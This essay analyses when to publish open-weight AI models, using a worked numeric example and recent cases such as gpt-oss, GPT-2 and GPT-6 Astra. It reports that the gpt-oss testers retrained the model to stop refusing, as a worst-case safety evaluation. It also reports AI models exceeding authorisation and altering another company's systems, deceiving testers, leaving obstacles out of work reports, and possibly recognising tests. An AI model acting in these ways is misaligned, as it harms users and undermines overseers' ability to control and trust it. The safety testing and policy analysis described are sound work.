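Suppose a company could publish a model's weights today or in a year. Publishing today brings an early benefit of 10, in arbitrary units. There is a 5 per cent chance that the model proves harmful. If it does and nobody can recall it, the harm will be 500, so the average harm is 25. If it proves harmless, it will also bring a benefit of 40 in later years, or 38 on average. The table compares the company's choices using these invented numbers.

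| Choice | Early benefit | Later benefit | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, with no recall | 10 | 38 | 25 | 23 |
| Publish now, with recall once the harm reaches 20 | 10 | 38 | 1 | 47 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then publish | 0 | 38 | 25 | 13 |
| Wait a year, learn the answer, publish only if harmless | 0 | 38 | 0 | 38 |

If the company can't recall the model, waiting is worth 38 and publishing now is worth 23, because waiting gives up a benefit of 10 but avoids an expected harm of 25. Publishing now is still better than not publishing at all. If the company could recall the model after a harm of 20, the expected loss would be only 1 and publishing at once would be best. The early benefit of 10 justifies a risk of harm of up to 50 per cent when recall works, but only up to 2 per cent when it doesn't.

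Waiting helps only if the company learns something; otherwise it just loses the early benefit. If a year of tests would expose a harmful model with probability *s*, waiting avoids an expected harm of 25*s*, which exceeds the lost benefit when *s* is above 0.4. A company that expects *s* to be lower can't justify a delay this way, though if the possible harm is large enough, it should not publish at all.

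### If somebody else would publish anyway

Publishers often reply that their own release makes little difference. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could do with other tools. If others would publish an equivalent model anyway with probability *q*, the expected harm that this company adds is 25(1 − *q*). Once *q* exceeds 0.6, that harm is less than the early benefit of 10, so publishing is the better choice.

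The calculation discounts the harm but counts the benefit in full, which is right if the 10 is the company's own gain, such as new customers. If the 10 is a benefit to the public, an equivalent model from somebody else would also provide it, so the company adds only 10(1 − *q*). The balance is then −15(1 − *q*), which is negative for every *q* below 1. A company that uses this excuse and claims to benefit the public therefore needs to show that its model does some good that the equivalent wouldn't.

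The excuse also depends on what other publishers do, and they may be using it too. Suppose five companies have equivalent models, and each thinks that each of the other four has a 21 per cent chance of publishing. The chance that at least one of the four publishes is 1 − 0.79⁴, or about 61 per cent, so each company decides to go ahead. All five then publish, and each can correctly say that its own release added nothing, but the expected harm is still 25. If each had expected the others to hold back, *q* would have been zero and none would have published.

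Each release also raises *q* for the next decision, because other developers can build on the published weights or train on the model's answers, and competitors come under pressure to match it. It also raises the standard against which the next model is judged. If ten successive models are each 5 per cent more capable than the best one already public, each may seem a minor advance, even though the tenth is 63 per cent more capable than the best model that was public before the first.

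Still, *q* is high for a developer well behind the best public model, and holding that model back would protect nobody. Near the frontier, an equivalent may be only months away, in which case a release brings the harm forward by those months. The added damage depends on how much defenders could have repaired in that time.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In July 2025, OpenAI indefinitely postponed the release of gpt-oss, two open-weight models, to run more safety tests. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) attributes the delay partly to the fact that nobody can retract published weights. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI published the models in August, after a delay of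 less than four weeks.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions that staff investigated besides testing the model as published. The first was whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach the company's "High" danger level in biology or hacking. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

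*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers took the role of an attacker with expert knowledge and millions of dollars of computing, though not enough to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, without losing general ability. They then trained it further on biology, with a web browser for research, and separately on hacking puzzles.

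The retrained model scored below o3, a hosted OpenAI model, overall in both fields. It beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", and its internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss was also below that level. The comparison with open models was closer. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the retrained model scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It also clearly beat three rival open models at solving laboratory problems. But on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to it.

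Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. But they could test only the methods they had in 2025, and anyone who keeps the weights can apply better methods later. That possibility matters less now that people can download much more capable models.

They also write that they gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases, because nobody can do much about a model once it is public. Rival open models are a better baseline than o3, because OpenAI could withdraw o3 or improve its safeguards, while copies of DeepSeek's R1 will stay in circulation.

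OpenAI seems to have applied a stricter standard to gpt-oss, which it couldn't recall once published, broadly in line with Arrow and Fisher's argument. It was already hosting ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as having "High" capability in biology, but it published gpt-oss only after concluding that even deliberate retraining left the model below that level.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can also learn about misuse by releasing a model in stages. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote text, but published only a small version with 124 million weights. It held back the full version, with 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

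In the worked example, a small version might bring an early benefit of 4 and, if it proved dangerous, do a tenth of the harm, for an average harm of 2.5. Publishing it would be worthwhile even without recall, and the company would learn something about the full version. Starting with a small version works less well if the dangerous ability appears only at full size. Others may also publish a similar model first. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University published their own imitation of the full GPT-2, made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. After that, OpenAI was mostly delaying the release of a model that people could already approximate.

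Today developers more often stage a release by choosing who gets access to a hosted model. OpenAI first previewed its GPT-5.6 models with a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. In August 2026 it slowed the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, meaning the model might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

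GPT-6 Astra went to selected organisations on 3 September and was due to reach paying customers within days. OpenAI kept the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). By then the company had concluded that the model reached the critical level. Hosting the model made a partial release possible, because OpenAI could give different customers different safeguards.

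A developer that intends to publish weights can start with a hosted version and publish only after watching people use it. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 as a hosted model on 9 July 2026, and on 5 August it disclosed that the model had altered another company's internal systems during security testing. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) explains that an outside testing firm had left a route to the internet open by mistake. If Meta had published the weights in July, people would have had copies for almost four weeks before the disclosure. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and can examine the fault before it does.

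### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had abandoned the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model would have run in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's programming tool, and handled more complex tasks without help. The company gave reasons other than being unable to recall the model after release.

In Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it told users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. None of these problems concerns recall. Customers would have used GPT-6.1 Astra on servers that OpenAI controlled or had contracts for, so the company could have withdrawn it after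 launch, as it withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o.

Some harm would still have been permanent. A model that acts by itself can delete a customer's files or expose private records before anyone switches it off. Another OpenAI model had already got into the database of Australia's health system. Jain didn't give this risk as a reason, but it would justify more caution with such models than with ones that only answer questions.

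OpenAI published the safety report for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the report as finding that the new model behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 was better or worse than the cancelled model. Mowshowitz suspects that such tests become less reliable as models get better at recognising them. If that is right, *s* in the worked example is falling, and each month of testing is worth less.

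### What holding back costs

When developers keep weights private, researchers can't retrain the model to see whether its safeguards survive, examine how it works inside, or keep an exact copy for checking an experiment years later. A developer can give selected researchers special access, but it then chooses who studies its product. Keeping weights private may also hurt patients. On OpenAI's health tests, the larger gpt-oss model did nearly as well as o3, and the company expects open models to be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost can rule out a hosted service.

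Private companies made a broader case in July 2026, when US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared on X an open letter from 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes the letter's full text and reports that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August.

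The signatories accept that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they don't think this justifies a ban. They say open weights let small businesses and universities use advanced AI without training their own models, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They also argue that closed models are not inherently safe, since intruders can steal them and outsiders may not be able to detect their faults. If a few companies run all the advanced models, a failure at one of them affects everyone who relies on it.

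The nineteen-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 the month before had shown that a government can end access to a hosted model overnight. A customer with downloaded weights would have kept working through the suspension. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent similar action against open weights and considers the worry reasonable.

The signatories are right that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, but this is a less convincing argument for open weights, because defenders can have such models without everyone else having them, as they did in Project Glasswing. But open weights would also reach the small hospitals and volunteer programmers that such projects tend to miss.

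The letter also calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If this includes dangers that testers demonstrate before publication, it fits what OpenAI did for gpt-oss. If it means harm to actual victims, the rule is sensible for a hosted model but poor for public weights. In the worked example, the loss from waiting for such proof is 20 when recall works and 500 when it doesn't.

Many of the signatories have money at stake, because they sell chips, rent out computers or build products on open models. Companies that sell access to closed models have the opposite interest, yet OpenAI and Google signed within days. Anthropic had not signed, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, accuses it of refusing to defend an argument it had made on its own behalf in June. The cases are only partly alike, because in June Anthropic was defending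 a model it could switch off.

Holding back can also do damage that is hard to reverse. If a hospital spends five years building its systems around one company's hosted model, a public alternative in the sixth year may come too late to be worth the switch. A few firms could gain a lead that nobody else can close. Option value can therefore favor publishing as well as waiting. In the worked example, if a year's delay did lasting damage worth more than 15, publishing at once would be better even without recall. But the developer can stop the damage from growing by publishing on any day it chooses, whereas it can't withdraw what it has published.

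### Who should be able to stop a release

Most people in this dispute agree that model weights cannot be withdrawn once published. They disagree about how much evidence should be required to stop a release and who should decide. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports compulsory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and regards open models without dangerous abilities as a public good. People who take this position see permanence as a reason to test before publishing, while a developer that finds a danger can still keep the weights private.

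In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, calls permanence the strongest argument for restricting open weights but would allow publication by default. He thinks a government should block a release only with clear evidence that the model makes catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties, much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce that danger instead of moving the supply to another country. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model had crossed this threshold, though he thought one eventually would.

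Buytaert would still regulate each party for the part it controls. Developers would be responsible for testing and for the decision to publish, hosting sites for showing where files came from, product makers for what a model may do without approval, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where the law sets separate rules for carmakers, drivers and bars.

Buytaert's approach protects against officials who would block models on vague fears, a real danger given how little the government explained about Fable. It works less well when a model has a small chance of causing very great harm. A 5 per cent risk is hardly clear evidence that a model is dangerous, yet waiting was the better choice in the worked example. Under his rules a developer could still choose to wait, but a government couldn't force it to, and a developer with competitors has reasons to hurry.

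MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the government to review open-weight models before release and ban those that fail, but he opposes a general ban on open weights. The Trump administration's voluntary review programme apparently leaves out open-weight models, and MacCarthy argues that the reasons for checking closed models also apply to open ones. He sees no sense in requiring Meta to test Muse Spark 1.1 rigorously but not 1.2, merely because it plans to publish the weights of 1.2.

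The gpt-oss tests suggest that reviewers can remove an open model's safeguards themselves and judge the model by what it does without them. This is a better answer to the common objection that reviewing safeguards is pointless when anyone can remove them in minutes than MacCarthy's, which is that people can get round the safeguards of closed models too, for example by retraining the models. MacCarthy's reply doesn't quite answer the objection, because a company that offers retraining on its own servers can check the results and cut the customer off.

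Another objection is that a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy points out that most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented computers, and American law can reach those companies. He compares the ban to gun control, which reduces harm even though some criminals still get guns. But a ban, like a takedown, would do more against casual users than against a determined group, such as one making a biological weapon. A review is most effective before publication, when there are no copies for such a group to find.

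However, American reviewers can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing. If that developer would release an equivalent model anyway, a ban on an American model might fail Buytaert's second test. MacCarthy proposes making safety review a condition of selling in the United States, and using that condition as leverage for an agreement with China on narrow dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In the worked example's terms, he wants governments to lower *q* instead of taking it as given. China might refuse, but an agreement would make each developer's restraint more useful, because its competitors would be holding back too.
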